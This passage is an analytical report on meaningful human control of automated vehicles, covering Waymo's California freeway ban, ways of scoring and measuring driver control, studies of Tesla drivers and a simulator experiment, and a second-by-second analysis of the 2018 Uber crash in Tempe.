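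Police vehicles can be harder to interpret. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, perhaps so that someone can clear debris from the road ahead. Passing a slow vehicle is usually reasonable, so an automated car might pass the police vehicle using an empty lane that the officers are keeping clear.

An automated car has to identify the role of the person making a gesture and which vehicle it is meant for, as well as the movement itself. An officer has the authority to wave a car through a red light, but a passer-by does not. The officer may instead be waving to a vehicle in the next lane.

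These people also need information from the car. A human driver can nod to an officer, but an officer facing a driverless car can't easily tell whether it has registered the signal. It would help if the car slowed down early and officers had a quick way to speak to remote staff. Waymo has a specialist team in the United States that deals with police and collisions. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Speaking to remote staff is useful once a car has stopped, but officers holding back freeway traffic have no time to call, so the car has to respond to their vehicles without help.

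Texas will require licences and emergency response plans for robotaxis after some blocked emergency crews, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards with a similar aim. A fire crew can use a response plan to find out whom to call, but the car still has to recognise the crew.

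### Why California banned a car with a good crash record

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident that month, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280. A driver filmed it and the video spread on social media, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

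On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled such zones. The department noted that an incident on Highway 101 happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

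Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. It also suspended freeway driving elsewhere, affecting Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Less than two months earlier, Waymo had announced that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, or 841 fewer (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). The comparison covers 271 million miles (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

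Independent research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. Its vehicles had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

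The crash record is consistent with the reasons for the ban. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, even if a worker had to jump out of the way. Such events are also rare compared with ordinary driving. If Waymo's cars had caused ten more injury crashes in construction zones, its 82% figure would have fallen only to 81%.

A crash rate also measures only one of the things people want. Road workers don't want to be hit, but they also want traffic kept out so that they can turn their backs to it and concentrate on their work. A car that drives slowly into their work area and avoids everyone still fails at tracking, because it doesn't respond to their wish to keep traffic out.

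The ban could cause more injuries, because some passengers will travel instead with human drivers, who crash more often on average. But Waymo's 82% is an overall figure, so it does not show how much safer its cars are on freeways. The department had also tried narrower measures first. A ban limited to freeways, with stated conditions for lifting it, seems a reasonable response to cars that kept entering closures after Waymo had tried to correct the problem.

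### What the road can tell the car

Road authorities could help cars recognise closures by announcing them digitally. A roadside transmitter or a traffic management centre could send cars the position of a closure, the lanes affected and the time it ends. The Infrastructure Support for Automated Driving levels classify roads by how much of this support they provide.

| Level | What the road provides | What a car can learn about a lane closure |
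|---|---|---|
| E | Ordinary signs and markings | What its sensors detect on arrival |
| D | A digital map of the permanent layout and signs | The usual layout, which is now wrong |
| C | Digital messages about current conditions | The position of the closure, in advance |
| B | Data from roadside sensors about surrounding traffic | Also the queue beyond the car's view |
| A | Guidance for individual vehicles or groups | Also a recommended speed, lane or gap |

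At level D, the car has more information than at level E but may be more easily misled. Its map can show a closed lane as open. If the crew has not fully removed the old lines, the car may detect both the old and temporary markings and follow the wrong ones.

Even at level C, the lack of a message doesn't prove that the road is open. The transmitter may be broken, or the crew may have put out the cones before anyone entered the closure in the system. Designers should therefore let visible signs of a closure override a map or message that indicates an open road. If a message reports a closure but the car detects no cones, the car can slow down and request advice. This will cause some unnecessary delays when crews finish early and forget to cancel the message.

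Where roads provide no digital support, the car has to rely entirely on its sensors and remote staff. A manufacturer can limit the operational design domain to roads at level C or above, but then the car may lose its permission to drive when it enters a county with a smaller roads budget. Digital support also needs maintenance. Calvert and colleagues report trouble coordinating the software updates of automated mining vehicles and buses with the surrounding infrastructure. If a road authority changes its message format on Tuesday and cars don't receive compatible software until Friday, the cars may miss every new closure for three days.

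### The Operational Process Design diagram

Calvert and colleagues give designers a diagram, called Operational Process Design, that maps how people can change an automated car after its release. The car is at the centre, and two agents, the driving software and a human driver, can control it directly. Society and government influence the designers, who build human reasons into the software. The car then interacts with other road users and the road. Good or bad experiences feed back to designers and society, who may decide to change something.

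The diagram includes two kinds of updating:

- *Implicit proximal updating* is learning through use. After nearly hitting a vehicle that braked hard, a driver or self-learning software may keep a longer distance.
- *Explicit distal updating* is a deliberate change from outside. A manufacturer sends new software, for example, or a regulator requires drivers to take a course.

Calvert and colleagues leave out two other combinations because designers can't rely on them. A driver may set a speed limiter for one trip, or an authority may rebuild a road for other reasons and happen to improve control.

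Feedback can reach designers directly or through other people. In 2021, Mercedes-Benz found that some of its cars could show television and internet content while driving, reported itself to the American road safety agency and corrected the fault. Tesla disabled its video games only after press coverage and an investigation by the same agency. Waymo's freeway problems prompted both kinds of response, a pause by the company in May and a ban by the state in November. Direct feedback is faster, but it leaves the company to judge its own correction.

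The diagram needs two additions for practical use. It shows no remote agent among those who control the car directly, so a team designing a driverless service should add one. It should also allow for learning that makes control worse. For example, a driver who has watched the car handle fifty construction zones may learn to stop watching, and then fail to notice when the car enters the next one.

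### When an update makes people's knowledge false

Suppose a driver knows that lane keeping fails on a worn stretch of road near home and always steers there. An overnight update fixes that stretch but makes the car more likely to follow tar seams on another road. The next morning, the driver still steers on the worn stretch, where it is no longer necessary, and relaxes on the other road, where the car may now drift. The update may make the car safer on average, but it also makes the driver's knowledge of where lane keeping fails out of date.

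The same can happen to anyone who relies on knowing how the car behaves. These examples are invented:

| Person | What they know | What the update changes | How to restore their knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Where lane keeping fails | It now fails somewhere else | A notice before the first drive, with the new limit |
| Remote agent | After a "no", the car still waits for the bus's stop arms to fold | A "no" now makes it drive on | Practice with recorded scenes and a test before live work |
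| Police officer | The car stops for a person standing in front of it | It now tries to steer around the person | A briefing for police before release |
| Road authority | Cars can read its closure messages | They now need a newer format | A joint test before release |

An update can also create false confidence if it doesn't fix the problem it was meant to fix. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The agent in Michigan gave the wrong answer the following month. In November 2026, federal regulators were still investigating whether the software fix had worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). An agent who had heard only that the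 problem was solved would have had less reason to look carefully at the bus.

Waymo retrains and recertifies its remote agents every six months and holds other recurrent training. Zoox gives its staff additional training when it changes their tools or expands the area its cars serve. Training staff when something changes is better than waiting for a fixed date, since an update released the day after recertification could leave an agent's knowledge out of date for almost six months. Zoox's two triggers do not cover updates that change only how the car drives, but these should prompt additional training too.

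Written notices alone may not be enough for drivers. Calvert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had only an operating manual took almost ten times as long as people with specific training to pay full attention to driving when they had to. The experiment concerned initial training, but release notes resemble a manual and probably have the same weakness. Calvert and colleagues suggest a short course and mock exam for new car buyers. After a major update, a manufacturer could give drivers a two-minute version that covers only the changes and tests them on what they must now do differently.

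Most updates don't need this. If an update changes nothing that a person has to expect or do, a record for investigators is enough, and a notice would make people more likely to dismiss the next one. An urgent safety fix also can't wait until every owner has passed a test. The manufacturer can install the fix immediately but keep any new driving ability switched off until the person who must supervise it has shown they understand it.

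## Measuring whether human control is meaningful

A manufacturer can require drivers to pass a test before it switches on a new function, but the test has to measure the right thing. Regulators have the same problem when they assess whether anybody has meaningful control of a car. Researchers have tried to measure control with scoring tables, interviews with owners, and a simulator experiment that compared what drivers felt with what they did.

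### The evaluation cascade

Calvert and colleagues devised the evaluation cascade in 2019 to put a number on tracing. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it, an assessor lists the people who might be in control, such as the driver and the designers, and gives each of them a score from 0 to 5 on four aspects:

- A: the exertion of operational control over the car
- B: the involvement of a human
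- C: the person's ability to understand and use the system
- D: the person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it

The assessor then calculates the total:

1. For each aspect, take the highest score that anyone received.
2. Go through the aspects in order. If an aspect's score is higher than the result for the aspect before it, lower it to that result.
3. The result for aspect D is the final score.

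The highest score is used because if one person performs an aspect perfectly, the others' performance matters less. The cap exists because the later aspects depend on the earlier ones, and nobody can have meaningful control of a car that nobody operates or influences.

The published example is a car that either a human or the automation can drive.

| Aspect | Highest score | Result so far | Result so far if D alone rises to 5 |
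|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C: understanding the system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D: understanding one's responsibility | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The final score is 2 out of 5. It was fairly easy to establish that the car was under operational control and who exercised it, but people poorly understood the system and their own responsibility. If the manufacturer made every driver fully aware of their responsibility, the score for that awareness (D) would rise to 5, but the total would stay at 2 because the score of 2 for understanding the system would still cap it. This matters when a team decides what to improve first.

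Because every step keeps the lower number, the whole procedure reduces to

score = min(max A, max B, max C, max D),

where each maximum is taken over all the people on the list. The order of the aspects affects the intermediate results but not the final score.

### How nobody can be in control of a car that scores 5

Using the best-scoring person for each aspect can hide the responsibility gap that tracing is meant to prevent. In the earlier example, the driver accepts responsibility but overestimates the car, while the engineer knows its limits but assumes that drivers will cope. The scores for this example are invented.

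| Aspect | Driver | Engineer | Highest | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The car gets the maximum score even though neither person has both kinds of understanding. This can be fixed by taking the lower of C and D for each person, then using the highest of those results. The driver and the engineer both get 1, so the car gets 1. The corrected score can never be higher than the original, so any error the published method makes on this point is an overestimate.

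It also means that adding people to the list can raise the score but never lower it. A manufacturer could list a safety expert who scores 5 for both C and D but has no influence over the car. This would pass even under the repaired version unless the assessor also required the same person to be involved.

The scores are judgements. If two assessors disagree by a point about the lowest aspect, the total may change, while a disagreement about a higher one may make no difference. Under the cap, a 2 for understanding the system also counts the same as a 2 for moral awareness, which is hard to justify because the two have no common unit. The result also depends on the situation the assessor assumes. According to *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, researchers have applied the cascade by assuming an inattentive driver who struggles to take back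 control. The same car could score higher with an attentive driver.

### What five experts made of it

The firefighting study examined the method without operating a robot. The planned robot would make ordinary decisions itself and pass moral ones to a human operator. Five experts in engineering, law, human factors and computer science spent 90 minutes discussing six deliberately provocative statements about measurement.

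Most of them considered the cascade valuable, and none knew a better way to quantify tracing. Some thought it missed parts of tracing, which an assessor might capture by adapting the cascade to the setting. All five opposed a pass mark and said designers should aim for the highest possible score. One objected that a threshold automates a decision a person ought to make. Aiming for the highest score is reasonable advice for designers, but somebody has to decide what is good enough before a regulator can approve or refuse a car.

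The experts also wanted to see every score, not only the total. The researchers compare an overloaded operator, whose capped scores are 3, 3, 0 and 0, with an inexperienced one, whose scores are 3, 3, 2 and 2. The overloaded operator has the lower total, but their only problem may be that they can't interact with the robot in time, which sending fewer messages could fix. The inexperienced operator may be weak at understanding the robot, interacting with it and recognising their responsibility, which would take more work to fix.

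Everyone in this single session had published on meaningful human control, and only one person coded the transcript. The results are therefore better evidence of how specialists would improve the cascade than of whether it works.

The most useful result is a proposal to replace some of the judgements with measurements. To measure understanding, researchers pause a simulation at random moments and ask the operator what is happening and what the machine will do next. The percentage of correct answers is the score. To measure the ability to intervene, they plant errors and count how often the operator corrects them:

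hit rate = hits / (hits + misses),

true discovery rate = hits / (hits + false alarms).

The researchers suggest that these measures could also work for drivers. If a simulated car makes 20 dangerous errors and the driver corrects 18, the hit rate is 90%. If the driver also intervenes 12 times when the car is driving safely, 18 of the 30 interventions were needed, so the true discovery rate is 60%. Two of the experts thought such false alarms hardly matter for human control. They matter more in traffic, because a driver who brakes hard on a motorway for no reason endangers the people behind.

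A hit rate does not explain why operators missed. If the operator was overloaded, all the experts took a miss as a sign that control was lacking, since the system required too much of a person. If the operator had no means of noticing the problem, the responsibility may lie with the designer. The researchers therefore recommend interviewing operators after the simulation. They also recommend many simulated runs, because an operator can make a mistake despite being properly in control or succeed by luck without it.

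### What Tesla owners reported

Two studies searched the same set of interviews for signs of tracking and tracing. Researchers had interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both level 2 systems, and each study used 99 of the interviews. The researchers recruited participants, mostly in North America, through online Tesla groups and personal referrals, and interviewed them on Zoom for an average of 78 minutes.

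Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) examined tracking in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. Their program found passages where a word about a driving task, such as "brake", appeared near a word about safety or trust, such as "relax" or "rely". The researchers then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

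| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Feeling unsafe was a dependable sign of poor tracking. In all 37 cases where the driver felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what the driver wanted. Feeling safe was a weaker sign of good tracking. In 13 of 54 cases, about a quarter, the driver felt safe even though the car had not done what they wanted. One of these drivers felt safe because they nearly always kept a foot on the accelerator in case the car braked suddenly, which is evidence about the driver's abilities and not about the car's response to reasons.

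Some of the classifications are debatable. One driver liked that the car kept its indicator on throughout a lane change, whereas people sometimes let it blink only a couple of times. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons, because the car behaved differently from a human.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, then examined four safety features. For each relevant passage, they assessed the manufacturer's expectations by asking whether the feature had worked as Tesla's website describes, and the driver's expectations by asking whether the driver felt safe or trusted the feature.

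Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance did well on both questions in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings had mixed results. They reacted to vehicles that drivers had not seen, but also to hazards that did not exist, and they missed debris on the road. Drivers were sometimes unhappy even when a feature worked as described. One car stayed in its lane but came so close to parked vehicles that the driver felt very unsafe.

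In this second study, no driver felt positive about a feature that had failed to work as intended. In the first, drivers felt safe in 13 cases where the car had not done what they wanted. Both studies used the same interviews, so the difference must come from what the researchers searched for and how they classified it. Tracking scores from different coding schemes therefore can't be compared.

Both standards in the second study also have gaps. If Tesla's own description is the test of whether a feature works, the company could improve its result by promising less. Drivers also can't report a failure they don't know about. For example, the driver who died in the 2016 crash with the truck might have said he felt safe until moments before it.

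### Following instructions is not the same as understanding

Suryana and colleagues took their tracing criteria from Tesla's instructions to keep both hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it.

Thirty-nine drivers described keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 described using one. Sixteen said that their use of their hands depended on the system, 26 said this of their alertness and 28 of their readiness to intervene. These drivers were typically more relaxed with Autopilot, especially on motorways, and more careful with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they trusted less. Some rested the weight of a hand on the wheel, or jiggled the wheel when prompted, so that the steering sensor would detect them. Nineteen drivers said that they were responsible for the car. The researchers concluded that neither system fully met the requirements of meaningful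 human control.

The conclusion is plausible, but the criteria measure how well drivers follow instructions more than how well they understand the car. A driver who keeps one hand on the wheel but knows exactly where lane keeping fails might be closer to meeting the tracing condition than one who keeps both hands on the wheel but misunderstands how the car works.

The figure for responsibility is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers kept only categories that at least five drivers mentioned. If four drivers had denied being responsible, their view would not appear in the results.

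Self-report has its own problems. The participants belonged to online Tesla groups or knew someone who did, and Tesla had selected the Full Self-Driving Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they were probably keener and more careful than ordinary owners. Many people would hesitate to admit on video that they don't typically stay fully attentive, and the researchers had no data from the cars to check the answers against. Drivers had little reason to invent lapses in attention, so their admissions of inattention are more believable than their claims of attention. The study is therefore good evidence that attention drops when drivers trust the automation, but it does not reliably show how often this happens.

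### Comparing what drivers feel with what they do

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* combined ratings with measured behaviour. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community in Delft, wore virtual reality headsets and steered a car along 1.4 kilometres of rural road. The car kept a constant 50 km/h, and participants had no pedals. To overtake slower vehicles, they had to move into the opposite lane and avoid oncoming traffic.

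Each person drove once manually and eight times with automation. Four automated drives used shared control through forces on the steering wheel (haptic shared control), and four used traded control. Under traded control, the automation gave up control when the driver's steering force exceeded a low threshold, and began to take it back after the force had stayed below that threshold for one second.

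In every automated drive, the car at some point steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them. The driver had to prevent the crash.

After each automated drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. The researchers based five of them on the properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed. These five statements covered whether the driver had enough control, whether the car understood the driver's intentions, whether the driver understood the car, whether the two were working towards the same goal, and whether the driver felt responsible. The other two covered whether the driver felt safe and trusted the car.

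They also measured behaviour. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much behaviour usually varies between drives.

| Measure | Shared compared with traded control | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 shorter | below 0.001 |
| Number of takeovers | 1.37 more | below 0.001 |
| Greatest steering force by the driver | 0.57 lower | below 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer | 0.03 |
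| Conflict between steering forces, steering reversals, jerkiness, deviation from the planned path | No clear difference | 0.36 or higher |

The two largest differences are hard to interpret because the researchers had to define reactions and takeovers differently for each mode. A takeover began when the two steering forces conflicted under shared control, but when the automation disengaged under traded control. Steering force and time to collision mean the same thing in both modes, so they are better evidence that shared control helped, though the differences are smaller.

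Participants also rated shared control higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as leads for later experiments. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. The researchers had told participants beforehand that they were responsible, and this seems to have been enough to make them feel responsible, whether or not the system gave them a fair chance to act on that responsibility.

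### Feeling understood by a car that understands nothing

The researchers made 15 predictions about how ratings would relate to behaviour. Only the predicted link between conflicting steering forces and feeling less understood held (slope −0.34, p = 0.001). Another relationship was significant but the opposite of what they predicted, as drivers who reacted later to the failure felt that they had more control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014).

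With 15 tests at the usual 5% threshold, one false positive would not be surprising. The standard correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.003. The result for conflicting forces is still significant at that level, but the result for reaction time is not. If the reaction-time result is real, one explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger movement, which makes people more aware that they are steering. A manufacturer that designed for high ratings could then unintentionally encourage late reactions.

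The confirmed result also shows that ratings of this kind measure how the interaction feels and cannot establish tracking. The automation followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to anyone's intentions, yet how understood drivers felt depended on how hard the wheel resisted them. A manufacturer could therefore raise their ratings by softening the steering, without making the car any more responsive to reasons.

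Participants also answered open questions in writing after the drives. They said subtle steering forces helped when the forces matched what they wanted. One person felt less responsible under shared control because the car seemed to force certain movements, and another felt less responsible under traded control because they could leave the wheel alone. Distrust made some people feel more responsible. Two researchers sorted the answers into factors, initially agreeing on two-thirds of 57 items and settling the rest by discussion.

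The experiment provides little evidence about long, uneventful trips. The automation failed in every automated drive, about once every two minutes, which keeps people more alert than an owner's daily commute does. The drivers also had no brake pedal, so they couldn't respond as many people would in a real car. The experiment was presented mainly as a demonstration of a method.

### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

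Suryana concludes in the dissertation that researchers can detect some tracking in recorded behaviour if they look at particular moments, but that they cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone.

Tracking concerns what the car does, so some of it can be observed. If a driver steers left to give a cyclist room and the car pushes right, the recorded forces show that the car was not following the driver's intention. Averaging the forces over the trip would hide this. The simulator drives lasted about 103 seconds, so a dangerous two-second struggle would take up less than 2% of the recording. The forces also don't show why the two conflicted, which an evaluator must know to decide whether the car should have given way.

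Tracing concerns what people understand and accept, which recordings of behaviour, like driver monitoring, do not capture. The person who satisfies the tracing condition may also be an engineer or a remote supervisor, whose knowledge can't be detected from the driver's movements.

Suryana goes further in the propositions accompanying the dissertation, stating that operators will feel responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. The Tesla interviews fit this claim, since drivers relaxed with the system they trusted more. If the claim is true, supervision will weaken as automation improves, and measurements from a system's first months will overstate how well its drivers supervise it later.

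### A test plan

A test team can combine these methods. The simulator study recommends first choosing a situation in which the human's reasons may conflict with the automation's, then choosing questions and measurements to suit it. A car stuck behind a cyclist is one such situation.

| Stage | Tracking: does the car respond to people's reasons? | Tracing: does somebody understand the car and accept responsibility? |
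|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Change one reason at a time and check that the car's behaviour changes. Change something irrelevant and check that it doesn't. | Pause and ask what the car has detected, what it will do next and who must act. Plant failures, calculate the hit rate and ask about every miss. |
| On the road | Record corrections, steering conflicts and near misses as separate events. Ask the driver why they intervened, and ask cyclists and road workers about the car's behaviour. | Test owners, remote staff and engineers on the car's limits, at the start, after some months and after major updates. Ask each of them what they are responsible for. |
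| After a crash | Work out which reasons the car's software represented. Rerun the scene with the missing one added. | Establish who knew about the limit, who was able to act on it, and whether they had accepted that task before the crash. |

For the first simulation test, the team might replace a solid centre line with a dashed one, add an oncoming car, or move the cyclist further out. Before running the scenes, it should write down how the car should respond to each change, so that nobody can explain away a bad result afterwards. The tracking score is the share of changes to which the car responded correctly. The team should publish the failures along with the score, because ignoring an oncoming car is far worse than waiting too long at a dashed line.

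Planted failures should be rare and unpredictable, with many uneventful drives between them. The test also needs enough participants. If 24 people each face one failure and all prevent the crash, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 people without a single miss.

When a driver corrects the car on the road, the best time to ask why is soon afterwards, once the car has parked. The car could ask, "You steered left at the junction. Was the car too close to something, or did you want a different lane?" The driver can answer in a few seconds, and the answer gives the reason for the correction, which the recording doesn't show. The car should rarely ask, or drivers will tap any answer to dismiss the question.

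The team can then use evidence to score the repaired cascade. The hit rate and the answers given during the pauses inform the score for aspect C, and interviews inform the score for aspect D. Each person still has a separate row, and the report gives all the scores. Scoring would still involve judgement, especially for D, but another assessor could check the evidence behind the scores.

### What to record so that tracing is possible

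An investigator who has only the car's speed and braking data can reconstruct the crash but cannot determine who understood the danger. Tracing requires records from both the car and the organisations behind it.

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data around the event, and what the car detected | Did the car miss the cyclist, or detect the cyclist and pass too closely? |
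| The paths the car considered, with any scores and weights | Which reason decided the manoeuvre? |
| Active mode and every message shown, with times | What could the driver have known? |
| Steering, pedals and driver monitoring signals | What did the driver do, and were they facing the road? |
| Software version, settings and limits of the operational design domain | Which version of the system was driving, and was it meant to be used there? |
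| Questions sent to remote staff, the images they saw and their answers | Did the agent have enough information and time? |
| Important design decisions, known limits and who approved them | Who accepted this risk, and what did they know? |
| Training, test results and update notices | What had the driver or agent understood beforehand? |

The car and the remote control centre can produce the first six automatically, but the last two require people to keep records before anything goes wrong. These early records are essential for tracing because, after a crash, everyone involved knows about the limit that caused it and may sincerely misremember when they learned it. A driver's test result from the month before the crash is therefore better evidence of what they understood than an interview the week after.

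A car driven by a single neural network may have no scores or weights to record. Its manufacturer can instead keep the sensor data and the exact software version, so engineers can rerun the scene and change one thing at a time.

All the records need a common clock. Xiaomi's timeline of the Anhui crash, for example, left the moment of impact uncertain by two seconds, and a car at 97 km/h covers 54 metres in that time.

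Recording drivers' faces and the people around a car also intrudes on their privacy. Deleting the detailed data after about a minute unless there is a crash, a hard correction or a near miss would limit this, but the car would then keep no data about dangers that neither it nor the driver detected. Saving a small random sample of ordinary driving, with faces blurred, would capture some of those cases. The manufacturer usually holds most of these records and may be at fault, so investigators need direct access to a copy that the manufacturer cannot alter.

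## Why it is hard to fix every component at once

A team can use tests and records to find where control fails, but it still has to decide what to repair. Repairing everything at once is hard for five reasons. One weak part can cancel out the strengths of the others. The number of interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Improving one part can make another worse. The parts belong to different organisations. Finally, some of the links between parts have no usable mathematical description. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 involved all five problems, and investigators reconstructed it almost second by second.

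### The last six seconds before the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Uber was using the car to test its own automated driving system, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

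| Time before impact | Part | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Operator | Looked down towards a phone that was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | Perception | Radar detected the woman about 107 m ahead and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Perception and prediction | The classification kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. The car predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
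| 1.5 s | Planning | The woman was partly in the car's lane, and the car planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Braking logic | The car registered an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 s | Operator | Looked up |
| 0.2 s | Alert | A sound told the operator that the car was about to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | Operator | Turned the wheel, at 63 km/h |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that she was crossing. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

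The braking logic defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had added the one-second pause so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the pause began. Uber had designed the car to brake hard after the pause only if it could still avoid the collision, not just to make an impact less severe.

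The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. On the night of the crash, they looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second person in the car. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of drugs.

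### Which single repair would have prevented it?

| Repair | Evidence | Would it have prevented the crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave Volvo's own emergency braking on | Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 km/h in three | Probably |
| Improve perception and prediction | In a simulation by Uber, its software of September 2018 recognised her 4.5 s before impact and started braking more than 4 s before | Probably |
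| Have an attentive operator | The NTSB estimated that the operator would have had 2 to 4 s to notice her and respond | Probably |
| Sound the alert when the emergency began | The alert would have come 1.2 s before impact, and the operator looked up 0.2 s later anyway | Probably not |
| Remove only the one-second pause | A rough calculation from the recorded speeds | No, but the impact would have been slower |
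| Keep the second operator, or check the recordings regularly | Nobody tested this | Unknown |

Even without the pause, another limit would have delayed hard braking. The car was about 22 m from the woman when the pause began. If it had braked immediately but kept to Uber's limit of 5 m/s³ on how quickly braking could build up, it would still have hit her at 50 to 55 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at about 35 km/h.

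Three of the repairs would therefore probably have been enough on their own. The evidence for two of them comes from companies simulating their own products, and Volvo assumed that its sensors worked ideally. The car was also travelling at about 69 km/h, the highest speed at which Volvo's pedestrian function was meant to work. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

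One repair would not prevent every crash. Better prediction of pedestrians would not help a car that fails to distinguish a truck from the sky, and emergency braking would not keep a slow car out of a closed lane. Before the Uber crash, nobody knew which repair would matter. Uber also had reasons for switching off the emergency braking and adding the pause.

### One weak part can cap the whole

Driving depends on a chain of parts, and a strong part often can't make up for a weak one. (Likewise, the evaluation cascade's score can't exceed its lowest entry.) In the Tempe crash, longer-range sensors might have helped little, because the prediction software would still have discarded what they recorded.

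Small weaknesses also add up when no part is especially bad. Suppose ten parts have to work for a car to get through a junction safely, including the camera, the prediction software, the brakes, the lane markings and the driver's attention. If each works 95% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten work together about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Making one part perfect raises this only to 63%. For all ten to work together 95% of the time, each would have to work about 99.5% of the time.

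The parts probably do not fail independently, however. Heavy rain at night can blur the camera, hide the lane markings and make it harder for the driver to see, all at once. All ten parts would work 95% of the time if they always failed together, but only 50% of the time if no two ever did. Shared failures therefore increase the proportion of trips on which everything works, but they make the other trips much more dangerous, because parts that might have compensated for one another fail at the same moment.

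### Interactions outgrow the parts

Twenty components form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), and forty form 780, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Twenty components also form 1,140 groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, but engineers have to find the harmful ones, which they can't do by testing each component alone.

In Uber's test cars, Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's automation could interfere with each other. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The two systems could also send conflicting commands to the brakes, and the brake module had no rule for which should take priority. Volvo and Uber regarded the systems as incompatible, so Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's automation was on. After the crash, according to the NTSB, Uber moved its radars to another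 frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would have priority in which circumstances. Leaving the emergency braking on therefore required changes to the radars and the brake commands, and the cooperation of two companies.

Changing a component also means rechecking its interactions with the others. In a system of 20 components, replacing one affects 19 pairwise interactions, and a software update may change several components overnight.

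### Improvements conflict

The one-second pause was meant to improve safety by giving the software time to check for false alarms, since a car that brakes violently for a shadow may be hit from behind. But it also delayed braking when the danger was real. Any threshold for emergency braking involves the same trade-off, unless engineers improve the perception it relies on.

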